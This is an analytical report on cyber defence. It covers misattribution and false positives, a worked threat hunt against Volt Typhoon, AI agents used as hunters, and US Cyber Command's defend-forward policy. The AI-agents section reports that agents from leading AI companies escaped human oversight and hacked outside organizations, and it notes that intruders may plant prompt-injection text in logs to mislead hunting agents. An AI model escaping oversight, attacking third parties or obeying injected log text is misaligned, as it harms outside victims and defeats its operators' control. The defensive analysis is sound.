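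They interpreted almost everything he did as preparation for an attack. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. Ahmadi's boss handed him a laptop bag, which matched intelligence about the airport attack. He filled containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the analysts thought the containers were explosives. Airwars (2023), which tracks civilian deaths, found in the military's declassified investigation that an official even thought it suspicious that he loaded the car carefully. An ordinary aid worker might do all of these things, so even together they were weak evidence. The team also did not know that one of his stops was his employer's office, which would have pointed toward his innocence.

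The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported that he found no crime. McKenzie had said the strike was not rushed, but Said thought eight hours was too short for careful analysis. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for innocent explanations. Said proposed giving this job to a red team, a group that challenges the main team's conclusions.

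The misreading continued after the strike, when a large fireball seemed to confirm that the car had held explosives. Investigators later concluded that a propane tank had most likely caught fire. The mistake became public because reporters from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* separately reconstructed Ahmadi's day. On September 11, Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) summarized their evidence that he had been carrying water, and McKenzie admitted the error six days later.

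Few strikes get this much scrutiny. Just Security asks whether the military has treated gas tank explosions in other strikes as proof that it hit a bomb maker. Airwars describes a 2016 strike in Raqqa, Syria, that killed at least seven civilians. The US-led coalition had watched their building for six hours and wrongly concluded that they were carrying weapons. If nobody investigates a mistaken strike, it can count as a success, which makes the false-positive rate look lower than it is.

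American forces had also closed the airport gates for a time, a precaution that was easier to reverse. This slowed the evacuation but, McKenzie said, made the airport harder to attack.

### False clues in Olympic Destroyer

Sometimes the attacker creates the misleading evidence. On February 9, 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program called Olympic Destroyer shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the website where spectators printed their tickets. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist by researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes how one company linked the code to Chinese hackers while another saw similarities to the work of the Lazarus group, which is widely believed to be North Korean. Having so many companies examine the same code also made it more likely that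 one of them would act on a false clue.

Kaspersky then found what looked like proof in Olympic Destroyer's Rich header, a hidden record in most Windows programs of the tools that built them. The header matched known Lazarus software perfectly and matched no other file in the company's collection. But an attacker could copy the header on purpose, so the match was weaker evidence than the calculation for rare threats would suggest. That calculation assumes that innocent parties match only by accident.

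Some of the researchers were suspicious because North Korea seemed to have no motive, since the sister of its leader, Kim Jong-un, was attending the ceremony. The program also used the password "123", while Lazarus normally chose passwords of 30 or more characters. When the researchers compared the program's header with its code, they found that the header described Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft programming tool, although the attackers had used the 2010 version. In a second article, Securelist described another copy of the program, apparently built in a hurry after the attack had started, in which the attackers had forgotten to fake the header.

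In October 2020 the Justice Department announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. According to Alston Privacy, the indictment describes how they wrote the code to look like the work of Lazarus. If South Korea or the United States had retaliated based on the header, they would have hit the wrong country, perhaps as the attackers intended. A government with a very low threshold for striking is especially easy to manipulate this way.

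### The No-IP seizure

Defenders can also identify the threat correctly and still hit more than the threat. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over more than 20 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a Nevada company whose service lets people connect to computers with changing addresses, such as those that run home security cameras. Criminals were using the service to control infected computers. The judge granted the order without first hearing from No-IP.

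Microsoft had listed about 18,000 malicious addresses under No-IP's domains. It planned to block them and let all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the volume. According to No-IP, about four million addresses stopped working, or more than 200 for every malicious one on Microsoft's list. Microsoft had wrongly assumed that it could separate the criminals from everyone else after seizing the domains. No-IP said it would have blocked the malicious addresses itself if Microsoft had asked.

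Customers exposed the error almost at once by complaining that their services were offline. Microsoft acknowledged a technical error and returned the domains within days. In a settlement that July, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crimes.

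## Hunting for intruders inside one's own networks

Defenders don't need anyone else's permission to search their own networks, and a false positive usually just wastes an hour of an analyst's time. Threat hunters use this freedom to look for intruders, assuming that one has already broken in even though no alarm has gone off. Maxam and Davis (2024), in *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, compare them to soldiers who patrol inside a camp in case someone has slipped past the guards at the gate. US federal civilian agencies must hunt this way, and US military teams do so on the networks of allies who invite them.

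### A hunt from start to finish

*TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019) sets out a method that MITRE developed for US Cyber Command. "TTP" stands for an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures. In the example below, an imaginary water company with 1,000 computers uses the method to check whether Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has been inside its network. The description of the group's habits comes from *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a warning issued in 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners.

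The hunters begin with a hypothesis about what the intruder would probably do. Volt Typhoon regularly copies the file in which a Windows network keeps its users' scrambled passwords, to crack them later on its own computers. The file is on a server called the domain controller, and Windows locks the file while the server is running. To get around the lock, the group has Windows take a snapshot of the whole disk and copies the file from that. The hypothesis is therefore that somebody has logged in to the domain controller with an administrator's stolen password, taken a snapshot and copied the password file.

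Next the hunters work out which records would show this. Sensors at the edge of the network would record very little, because the login and the copying happen between machines inside it. The hunters need the domain controller's log of which programs ran, when they ran, under whose account and what started them. They also need copies of that log on another machine, since Volt Typhoon deletes log entries to hide its activity. Most of this evidence is lost unless a computer records it at the time, so a company that never switched on logging cannot search past months. Daszczyszak and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 to 200 megabytes of Windows records a day were enough to detect 85 percent of the malicious programs that ran on a workstation. At the upper figure, the water company would store about 73 terabytes a year.

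The hunters then run the query, in this case for every snapshot of a domain controller's disk in the past year. Suppose it returns 380 hits. The nightly backup program made 365 of them, and an administrator can account for another 12. To filter out the backups, the hunters exclude only snapshots that the backup program itself started at its usual hour, because ignoring everything the backup account does would also hide an intruder who had stolen the account's password. Three snapshots remain, all made under the account of an engineer who was on vacation at the time.

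The hunters now check which computer the engineer's account logged in from, what it did before and after each snapshot, and which other machines it reached. In one of CISA's cases, the intruders had probably come in through an unpatched firewall.

A separate incident response team usually evicts the intruder, and it has to close every foothold at once. In this case the footholds include the passwords, because someone who has cracked the file can log in again as any employee. The company must therefore change every password, including those that only machines use.

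Finally, the hunters turn their query into a permanent alarm, which goes off whenever anything except the backup program takes a snapshot of a domain controller. A colleague tests it by imitating the intruder. The alarm is useful even if the hunt found nobody, because it can detect the next intruder within minutes.

Real hunts are less tidy. Maxam and Davis interviewed 11 hunters in the US Department of Homeland Security and found that their teams often started by looking for anything odd in the data and only then asked what it might mean. The two most common difficulties were judging how good a hunter is, and building and maintaining automation, which the last step depends on. The sample is small, and six of the 11 had worked with one of the two researchers, a former hunter.

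### Why behavior outlasts addresses

A simpler search compares the logs with a list of known bad internet addresses, domain names and file hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that identifies the file. Such searches take little effort, but an attacker can evade a hash match by changing a single character in the malicious program. Defenders also usually learn what to list only after the attacker has hit someone else.

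Addresses can go out of date within hours. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports findings by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecom company Lumen, that Volt Typhoon has reached its victims since late 2023 through chains of hijacked home routers and other devices. The group can build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes, and a session lasts about four hours on average. By the time a defender receives a list of the addresses, the group is probably using different ones.

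Intruders' behavior changes more slowly because the victim's technology limits it. There are only so many ways to get passwords out of Windows, and Daszczyszak and colleagues argue that intruders must either use a known one or put a lot of resources into inventing another. MITRE keeps a public catalog of these techniques, called ATT&CK. Even if Volt Typhoon changed its routers every four hours for years, the water company's alarm would still detect the group copying the password file from a snapshot.

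The drawback of hunting by behavior is that administrators do many of the same things as intruders. Volt Typhoon exploits this by "living off the land," which means using programs already on the victim's machines instead of bringing its own. CISA thinks the group may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so as not to look unusual. Because intruders are rare, a rule that flags a behavior is useful only if innocent people seldom do the same thing. A rule that flags copying the password file is therefore better than one that flags logging in from home. Searching for anything statistically unusual is harder still, because it requires defining "normal," which Daszczyszak and colleagues consider often futile on a large network.

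### Decoys that intruders reveal themselves by touching

Decoys produce few false positives because nobody has an honest reason to touch them. A decoy can be a honeypot, which is a fake machine that does no real work, or a fake document or password placed on a real machine. If someone logs in to the honeypot or tries the fake password, it is almost certainly an intruder, unless it was a curious employee or the company's own scanning software.

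Defenders were hunting for intruders inside their own networks before the web existed. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, discovered an intruder who kept hanging up before anyone could finish tracing the call. Stoll filled a directory with invented documents about a missile defense project, and the intruder stayed online reading them long enough for technicians in West Germany to complete the trace.

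If 50 of the 1,000 machines on a network are decoys and an intruder explores at random, he has a 64 percent chance of touching at least one decoy in his first 20 machines and a 90 percent chance in his first 45.

Careful intruders, though, choose where to explore. Volt Typhoon reads login records to learn who uses the network and when, so it might avoid a decoy server that nobody ever logs in to. Defenders can instead place decoys where the group is known to look. CISA reports that it went through the connections saved in PuTTY, a program that administrators use to reach other machines. A false entry there could lead it to a honeypot. But decoys won't expose intruders who already have what they want and have stopped exploring.

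### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the most common measure of how quickly defenders find intruders. Mandiant, a security company now owned by Google, has published the median dwell time in its own investigations since 2011. The median fell from 416 days in the first report (RSA Conference, *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*) to 14 days in 2025 (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). For the years between, the table also uses figures from Mandiant's earlier reports, as cited by Missouri State University (2013), Bruneau (*A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report*, 2016), Computer Weekly (*Average attacker dwell time nearly six months for EMEA, study shows*) and Google Cloud.

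| Investigations | Median dwell time | Share of intrusions that victims found themselves |
|---|---|---|
| First report (2011) | 416 days | 6% |
| 2013 report | 243 days | |
| 2015 | 146 days | |
| 2017 | 101 days | |
| October 2019 to September 2020 | 24 days | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% |

In the remaining cases, somebody else told the victim. In 2025, outsiders such as the police did so in 34 percent of all cases, and the attackers did so in 14 percent.

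These figures come from only one firm's cases, and other firms' figures differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* reports that Trustwave, another security company, found a median of 80.5 days in 2015 and 49 days in 2016. Mandiant's medians for those years were 146 and 99 days.

### Whether hunting shortened the stays

Better detection by victims probably explains part of the fall until 2020, since the share of intrusions they found themselves rose from 6 to 59 percent. How much of that rise came from hunting is unknown, because Mandiant classifies intrusions by who noticed them first and counts both hunts and ordinary alarms as internal detection.

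After 2020 this explanation works less well. The median time to detection fell from 24 days to 11 by 2024, but the share of intrusions that victims found themselves also fell, from 59 to 43 percent. The median hardly changed when victims found the intruder themselves, going from 12 days to 10, but it dropped from 73 days to 26 when outsiders alerted them (Kutscher, 2025, *M-Trends 2025*). Most of the later improvement therefore seems to have come from cases in which outsiders alerted the victim.

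Ransomware lowers the overall median time before an intrusion is discovered, as Mandiant has acknowledged. Criminals who encrypt a company's files and demand money have to announce themselves, and in 2025 they were the first to tell the victim in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases. In 2024, the median was five days when attackers told the victim.

A change in the mix of cases can greatly change the median length of intruders' stays, even if defenders get no better. Suppose a firm investigates 60 spies who each stayed for 120 days and 40 extortionists who each stayed for five. The median is 120 days. If the firm investigates 40 such spies and 60 such extortionists the next year, the median falls to five days.

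That trend reversed in 2025, when espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the groups Mandiant observed and financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 percent. The median dwell time rose by three days, although victims detected a larger share of the intrusions themselves. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT workers. Both kinds of intruder had a median dwell time of 122 days.

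Dwell-time figures also leave out intruders whom nobody has found. If a company starts hunting and discovers someone who broke in three years ago, that success raises the median dwell time. Dwell time is therefore a poor test of hunting. A better test would be to send the same team of friendly attackers against similar networks with and without hunters, and compare how soon each defender caught them.

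### Volt Typhoon

CISA and its partners found signs that the hacking group Volt Typhoon had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. Its victims included communications, energy, transportation and water companies. The group's choice of targets and its behavior did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. In one case it had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

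The group stayed hidden partly because, once it had working passwords, it mostly kept quiet and came back only occasionally for fresh ones. But each visit gave the defenders a chance to catch it. In one network it probably copied the password file from three domain controllers over four years, and an alarm like the water company's could have detected any of those copies. This suggests that at least some victims failed to find the group because they weren't looking in the right place. Some victims were small organizations with little capacity for security.

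Other intruders are harder to find because they hide in routers and similar devices that cannot run ordinary security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who used a back door called BRICKSTORM and stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered the intruders, they had deleted the record of how the intruders got in. Adding hunters does not help if they all depend on logs that the device never made or the company has deleted.

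The public warning in 2024 did not stop Volt Typhoon. Kapko reports that by October 2026 Black Lotus Labs had notified hundreds of victims of the group's newer operations, including water and energy organizations. The researchers caution that this is not a full count.

### Intruders who move too fast to hunt

Criminals often leave defenders far less time. In many ransomware attacks, one group breaks in and another does the damage. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the second group getting access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often prepares the second one's tools in advance. The second group may still take hours or days to spread through the network. Mandiant's red teams, which attack customers' networks to test them, need five to seven days on average to reach their goals, according to Google Cloud.

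Suppose hunters search the whole network at regular intervals and never miss an intruder. If an intruder arrives at a random moment and needs six days to reach his goal, a weekly hunt will catch him in time in 86 percent of cases, and a monthly hunt in 20 percent. If he needs only six hours, a daily hunt will catch him in time in 25 percent of cases. One hunt a year is enough to catch an intruder who stays for five years.

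Periodic hunting therefore works best against patient intruders. Stopping fast ones requires alarms that are always on and a person or automated system that responds immediately. Mandiant advises security teams to treat even minor alarms as urgent, because the first group's malware often looks harmless.

### AI agents as hunters

AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, could make hunting continuous. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) explains that, unlike ordinary alarms, which compare events with a fixed rule, agents can remember earlier events, fetch more logs when something looks odd, and check the users and machines connected with it.

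If an analyst needs 20 minutes to check each of the water company's 380 hits, the job takes about three weeks. If agents could do it reliably in an hour, hunters could run broader queries, which catch more intruders but also produce more false positives. Reliability is the main difficulty, because language models sometimes invent threats or miss real ones. An intruder might also plant text in a log to mislead the agent. This is a form of prompt injection, a technique that Mandiant's red teams have begun using in their tests.

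*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) reports measured results for a later step, shutting out an intruder whose methods the defender already knows. The researchers built emulated company networks that ran the real software of commercial firewalls, routers and switches. One agent proposed a defense, a second wrote the commands for it and a third criticized them. The researchers then repeated the original attack and counted the defense as a success if the attack got less far than before and the network's ordinary connections still worked.

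The team of agents succeeded in 46.7 percent of its attempts, compared with 10.7 percent for a single agent with the same model and tools. About three-quarters of the improvement came from dividing the work into roles and the rest from repeated criticism. A success rate below half can still be useful, because failures show up in the emulator before anyone changes the real network. As defenses were combined, the reduction in successful attack steps leveled off at 52 percent by the fourth defense. The agents used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so stronger ones might do better. But the attacker followed a fixed script, while a real intruder would look for a way around each new defense.

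The US Army wants AI agents to do more of the work. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a task force at Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of AI agents. Such teams defend military networks, and some of them hunt for intruders. The agents' roles include network analyst and analytic support. They train in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment, and humans check and retrain them before gradually letting them into the Army's network.

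Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that none of its agents had yet strayed. This matters because agents from leading AI companies had recently escaped human oversight and hacked outside organizations, but it does not show that the Army's agents are good at finding intruders. Eubank plans to loosen the agents' restrictions gradually as they learn. The Army has good reason to go slowly, because an intruder who took over an agent that can read every log and reach every machine would gain the same access.

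## US Cyber Command's doctrine of operating in foreign networks

Searching one's own network can catch an intruder only after he has broken in. US Cyber Command, the part of the American military that fights in computer networks, tries to reach him earlier, on the servers he attacks from or in other countries' networks that he has already entered. This policy, called defend forward, dates from 2018. Cyber Command carries it out through persistent engagement, which means continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace instead of responding to separate incidents.

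### The case against waiting

Three researchers developed the theory: Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government; Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command; and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati. In *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, they argue that the United States spent years applying the logic of nuclear weapons to cyberspace, where it did not fit. The country built powerful cyber weapons and held them in reserve, hoping that the threat of punishment would deter a major attack.

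The policy of threatening retaliation worked by its own standard, since no cyberattack on the scale of a war occurred. Meanwhile, North Korea stole money to pay for its missiles, and China copied American defense companies' designs. Each theft was too small to justify retaliation, but the losses added up.

Threats of punishment work badly against small attacks. Suppose a theft is worth $10 million to the thief and retaliation would cost him $1 billion. The threat deters him only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 1 percent. A government that has let hundreds of similar thefts pass will have trouble convincing him of that.

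The alternative theory starts from the fact that computers everywhere are connected, so rival states are in constant contact whether they like it or not. New weaknesses also keep opening as technology changes and old ones close. A state that waits to be attacked gives the initiative to whoever finds the next weakness first. Ordinary defense still helps, but according to NSI's *How strategy must align* (2023), a presentation on the theory, it works "only in the moment". An intruder blocked by a firewall today can try again tomorrow with the same people and tools. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, therefore called better defense necessary but not sufficient.

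In its 2018 vision statement, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, Cyber Command predicted that constant pressure would make adversaries shift resources to defense and attack less.

How well disrupting an adversary's operations works depends on how fast the adversary recovers. If an intruder's servers last 30 days before someone disables them, and he needs ten days to set up new ones, he can work 75 percent of the time. If he needs only one day, he can work 97 percent of the time. Volt Typhoon, which replaces its hijacked routers within minutes, would hardly be affected by losing a few. Disruption hinders an adversary more when it deprives him of something slow to replace, such as a software flaw that nobody else knew about.

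| | Deterrence by threat of punishment | Persistent engagement |
|---|---|---|
| When the defender acts | After a serious attack | All the time |
| What should stop the attacker | Fear of retaliation | Loss of access, tools and time |
| Sign of success | No major attack | Attacks continue but achieve little |
| How it fails | Attackers stay below the threshold for retaliation | Attackers recover quickly, or take the disruption for the start of something worse |

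In an essay for Lawfare, Fischerkeller and Harknett kept deterrence for armed conflict and proposed persistent engagement for competition below that level.

### The new authorities of 2018

In August 2018, a few months after Cyber Command issued its vision, President Trump signed a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. It let the defense secretary approve many operations without the long review by other agencies that rules from 2012 had required. That same month, Congress passed a law that treats secret military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the approval and oversight procedures for covert action. It also authorized the military to respond in foreign cyberspace to sustained campaigns of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

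The Pentagon made defend forward its official policy in a new cyber strategy in September 2018, and explicitly applied it to activity below the level of armed conflict. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s Updated Cyber Strategy Focuses on ‘Assertively Defending’ U.S. Interests* (2018) quotes officials' reasoning that the country "cannot afford inaction". The Biden administration kept the policy in the Pentagon's 2023 strategy.

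### Hunting in allies' networks

In a hunt forward operation, US teams search an ally's networks for intruders at the ally's invitation. Russian and Chinese hackers often use the same methods against several countries, so a team that finds them in a Balkan ministry may learn what they will try next in the United States. The invitation removes most of the legal difficulty because the network's owner has agreed to the search.

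Cyber Command sent the first such missions to Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine in 2018. The Americans work beside the host's technicians, much like the threat hunters at the imaginary water company. They give the host a list of what they found, and Cyber Command often publishes samples of the malicious code so that security companies can update their products. General Joshua Rudd, who has led the command since early 2026, told the Senate that such releases protect internet users and hinder authoritarian governments' operations.

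Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, counted more than 100 deployments to over 30 countries in recent years, including more than two dozen in 2025. A published malware sample stays useful for longer if other defenders watch for what the program does, not just for an identical file. Publication also reveals to the intruder what the Americans know, so the command has to weigh protecting many networks now against watching the intruder for longer.

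The mission that advocates cite most often took place in Ukraine in December 2021, two months before the Russian invasion. The Financial Times reported that Americans and Ukrainians found and dealt with malware capable of disabling computers across the national rail network. Millions of people later fled by train. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett suggest that this may be the first publicly known cyber operation that directly saved lives. Their argument is plausible, but nobody outside Russia knows whether its hackers would have activated the malware, or how long it would have stopped the trains.

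### Cutting off the Internet Research Agency

Defend forward can also mean entering an adversary's systems without permission. The Internet Research Agency was a company in St. Petersburg that ran thousands of fake American social media accounts to influence the 2016 US presidential election. On the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command blocked the company's internet access. *The Washington Post*, which revealed the operation the following February, reported that the outage lasted a few days and that some employees complained to their system administrators. A Russian news site linked to the company admitted damage to a disk controller and two hard drives but called the attack a failure.

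The operation aimed only to keep the agency offline for a few days, so that it could not spread false reports of fraud while officials counted the votes. Fischerkeller and his colleagues count the operation as a success, and also cite Cyber Command's action against TrickBot, a criminal network of infected computers, before the 2020 election. However, the public does not know what the agency would have done during those days in 2018. Most of its known influence campaign in 2016 consisted of months of posting, which a short outage would barely have affected.

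### Iran and Venezuela

Cyber Command has increasingly supported ordinary military operations. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an airstrike and the command instead attacked a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. GovConWire (2026) reports that the command targeted communications networks in the 2026 war against Iran, and that Pentagon officials described it as one of the "first movers".

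US Cyber Command took part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Trump and others attributed power cuts during the raid to a cyberattack. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) notes that experts thought hackers might have been involved, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the outages.

These operations go beyond the original idea. Cutting an enemy's communications just before bombing them is an ordinary part of an attack, and its success is little evidence that the command can stop hackers in peacetime. In September 2026, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, welcomed the change, describing cyber operations as more than a "cyber-on-cyber tool".

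### The strategies of 2026

The White House set out its approach in March 2026 in a document called *Cyber Strategy for America*. It promises to act "proactively to disable cyber threats" and not to confine American responses to cyberspace. Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026) found it noticeably shorter than its predecessors of 2018 and 2023, which ran to about 40 pages each. Much of the plan for carrying it out is classified, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*

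Observers disagree about how new the 2026 US cyber strategy is. According to RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), its priority on disrupting adversaries before they can act is a major departure, while The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026) describes an evolution that began in 2018. The second view fits the record better, since Cyber Command was already disrupting adversaries' operations in Trump's first term. The larger change is the emphasis on using cyber operations routinely and alongside other kinds of force.

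The Pentagon was due to follow with its own strategy. On September 2, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that the strategy would probably come out the following Tuesday. It is unclear whether it did, but Otto's account of a speech Sutton gave two weeks after that date mentions no new strategy.

Sutton gave Congress an outline of the Pentagon's cyber plans in April. The Pentagon intends to plan cyber operations together with all other kinds of warfare, gain an advantage over adversaries in cyberspace, and reorganize its cyber forces into more specialized teams. Defense One found a contractor's job advertisement that mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort but gave no details. In August the administration also moved to let vetted companies carry out approved operations against foreign criminals.

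### Why 8,000 missions prove little

Rudd told Congress that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 percent more than in 2024. He did not elaborate on the figures, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). If each hunt forward deployment counts as one mission, these deployments made up about 0.3 percent of the 2025 total.

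The number of missions is a poor measure of Cyber Command's success because a mission could be a months-long operation inside a foreign intelligence service or an afternoon's check of an American base. The number could also rise because adversaries attacked more often. Even a count of successful disruptions would be misleading if most of the targeted adversaries recovered within a week. A more useful measure would compare the days of work each adversary lost with the people the United States needed for the operation and the secret access to foreign networks it lost.

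Those resources are limited. Sutton said that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply", and Rudd told the Senate that his forces were too small for the threat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats That* (2026) casts doubt on whether the command can support a war and step up its separate disruption campaigns at the same time. A team helping to plan airstrikes on Iran cannot spend that week disrupting Chinese hackers.

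### Whether constant pressure has worked

Healey and Snyder (2026) sharply criticize the policy in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*. Jason Healey, who helped create the first US military cyber command in 1998, and the political scientist Jack Snyder looked for a fall in the number or severity of attacks by states after eight years of the policy and found no obvious decline. They also note that commanders report dozens of activities to Congress but no case in which an adversary backed down. In 2018, Healey had asked for criteria and a timetable for judging the policy, so that its supporters could not keep responding to disappointing results by asking for more of it.

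Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett would reject this test. They aim to keep attacks from having strategic consequences, whether or not the attackers change their minds. By that standard, continued attacks do not refute the theory. But the standard is hard to apply, because they do not say how large a consequence must be to count as strategic. Healey and Snyder hold Cyber Command to the goal it set for itself, which was to make cyberspace more secure and stable.

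China is a difficult case for either standard. The presence of the Chinese group Volt Typhoon in American water and power companies, apparently in preparation for a war, looks strategic by any definition. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026) told Congress that Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into telephone companies, have persisted even after defenders discovered them, and she called China's intent "undeterred".

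Supporters can reply that things would have been worse without the pressure. This may be true, but it is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened under the old policy, and the years since 2018 also brought a boom in ransomware and a war in Europe. The same difficulty weakens the critics' case, since attacks could have stayed level because the policy prevented an increase. The evidence supports the claim that Cyber Command can disrupt particular operations for a time, but not the larger claim that years of such disruptions have made attackers weaker.

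Healey and Snyder point to diplomacy as an alternative that had a visible effect. From 2013 the Obama administration pressed China at the highest level to stop stealing trade secrets, and the security company FireEye confirmed that such theft later fell steeply. This too is a single case, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of resuming the theft.

The policy can also harm allies. In *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (2019), the political scientist Max Smeets describes an earlier operation in which the command deleted Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany. The United States notified the German government but did not ask for its consent, which caused considerable frustration. Hackers like to work through servers in allied countries because the United States will hesitate to follow them there. If it operates there anyway, it may damage an ally's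 investigation or lose the ally's help in the next one.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into arming. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that the problem is especially bad in computer networks, because a state that wants to defend itself well has good reason to break into its rivals' systems.

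To know which tools a foreign hacking group will use next, a defender has to get into the group's computers. This can take months, so the defender has to start long before any crisis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, got into the computers of a group of Chinese military hackers and learned about targets they planned to attack.

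Suppose a Chinese engineer discovers the American program. It can read files and run commands, and whoever planted it could use it later to deliver something that destroys the machine. An intruder who only wanted warning of the next attack would have left much the same traces, so the discovery should not make the engineer think an attack is more likely than spying. But his superiors cannot risk being wrong about a missile base, so they will probably prepare for an attack. They may, for instance, order an intrusion into American systems to find out more. American engineers will then discover it and interpret it in the same way.

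Hunt forward operations mostly avoid the dilemma, because the host has invited the searchers and the adversary loses only access it had no right to. One of Buchanan's remedies, better basic security at home, is similarly unthreatening and reduces the need to look for intruders abroad.

Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that repeated contact in cyberspace has a calming effect because states gradually learn where the limits are. They call the result "agreed competition". Healey and Snyder doubt that rivals with such different goals can learn the same rules. They cite the US intelligence agencies' finding that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he took the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, and the Russian sports doping scandal for American operations against him. If he mistook a leak to journalists for an attack, he might well misunderstand an actual American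 intrusion.

### Evidence on escalation

When the policy was new, many people feared that it would set off a spiral of retaliation. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argued in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* that this fear focused too narrowly on destructive or lethal attacks. No American operation under the policy is publicly known to have led to war, and several kinds of research suggest that cyberattacks seldom escalate by themselves.

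Some of this research uses records of real incidents. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, examined 126 pairs of rival states and found that only 20 had fought in cyberspace, in 110 incidents that were mostly minor. *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compared the timing of 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 physical military actions in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. It found no sign that the cyberattacks affected the fighting on the battlefield.

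Other researchers have studied how people respond to hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017) analyzed wargames that the US Naval War College held every year from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 officials and military experts. In five of the six games, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, because they worried about escalation. For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider ran a survey experiment asking Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks.

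This evidence is only partly reassuring. Incident data leave out whatever governments kept secret, and members of the public do not decide whether to go to war. The records and wargames also come from before 2018, when the United States mostly held back, so they cannot show how rivals respond to years of continuous American intrusions.

The greatest danger may be how a government uses a successful intrusion. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players about a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a secret way to attack the other side's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons. More worryingly, teams that were overconfident in their secret attack planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

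Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, notes that no two nuclear powers of similar strength have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and concludes that research gives no basis for confidence that such operations would not escalate. His own theory was meant for competition short of war, so the evidence for its safety does not apply to the combined use of cyber operations and airstrikes that the Pentagon wants.

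### Britain and Japan

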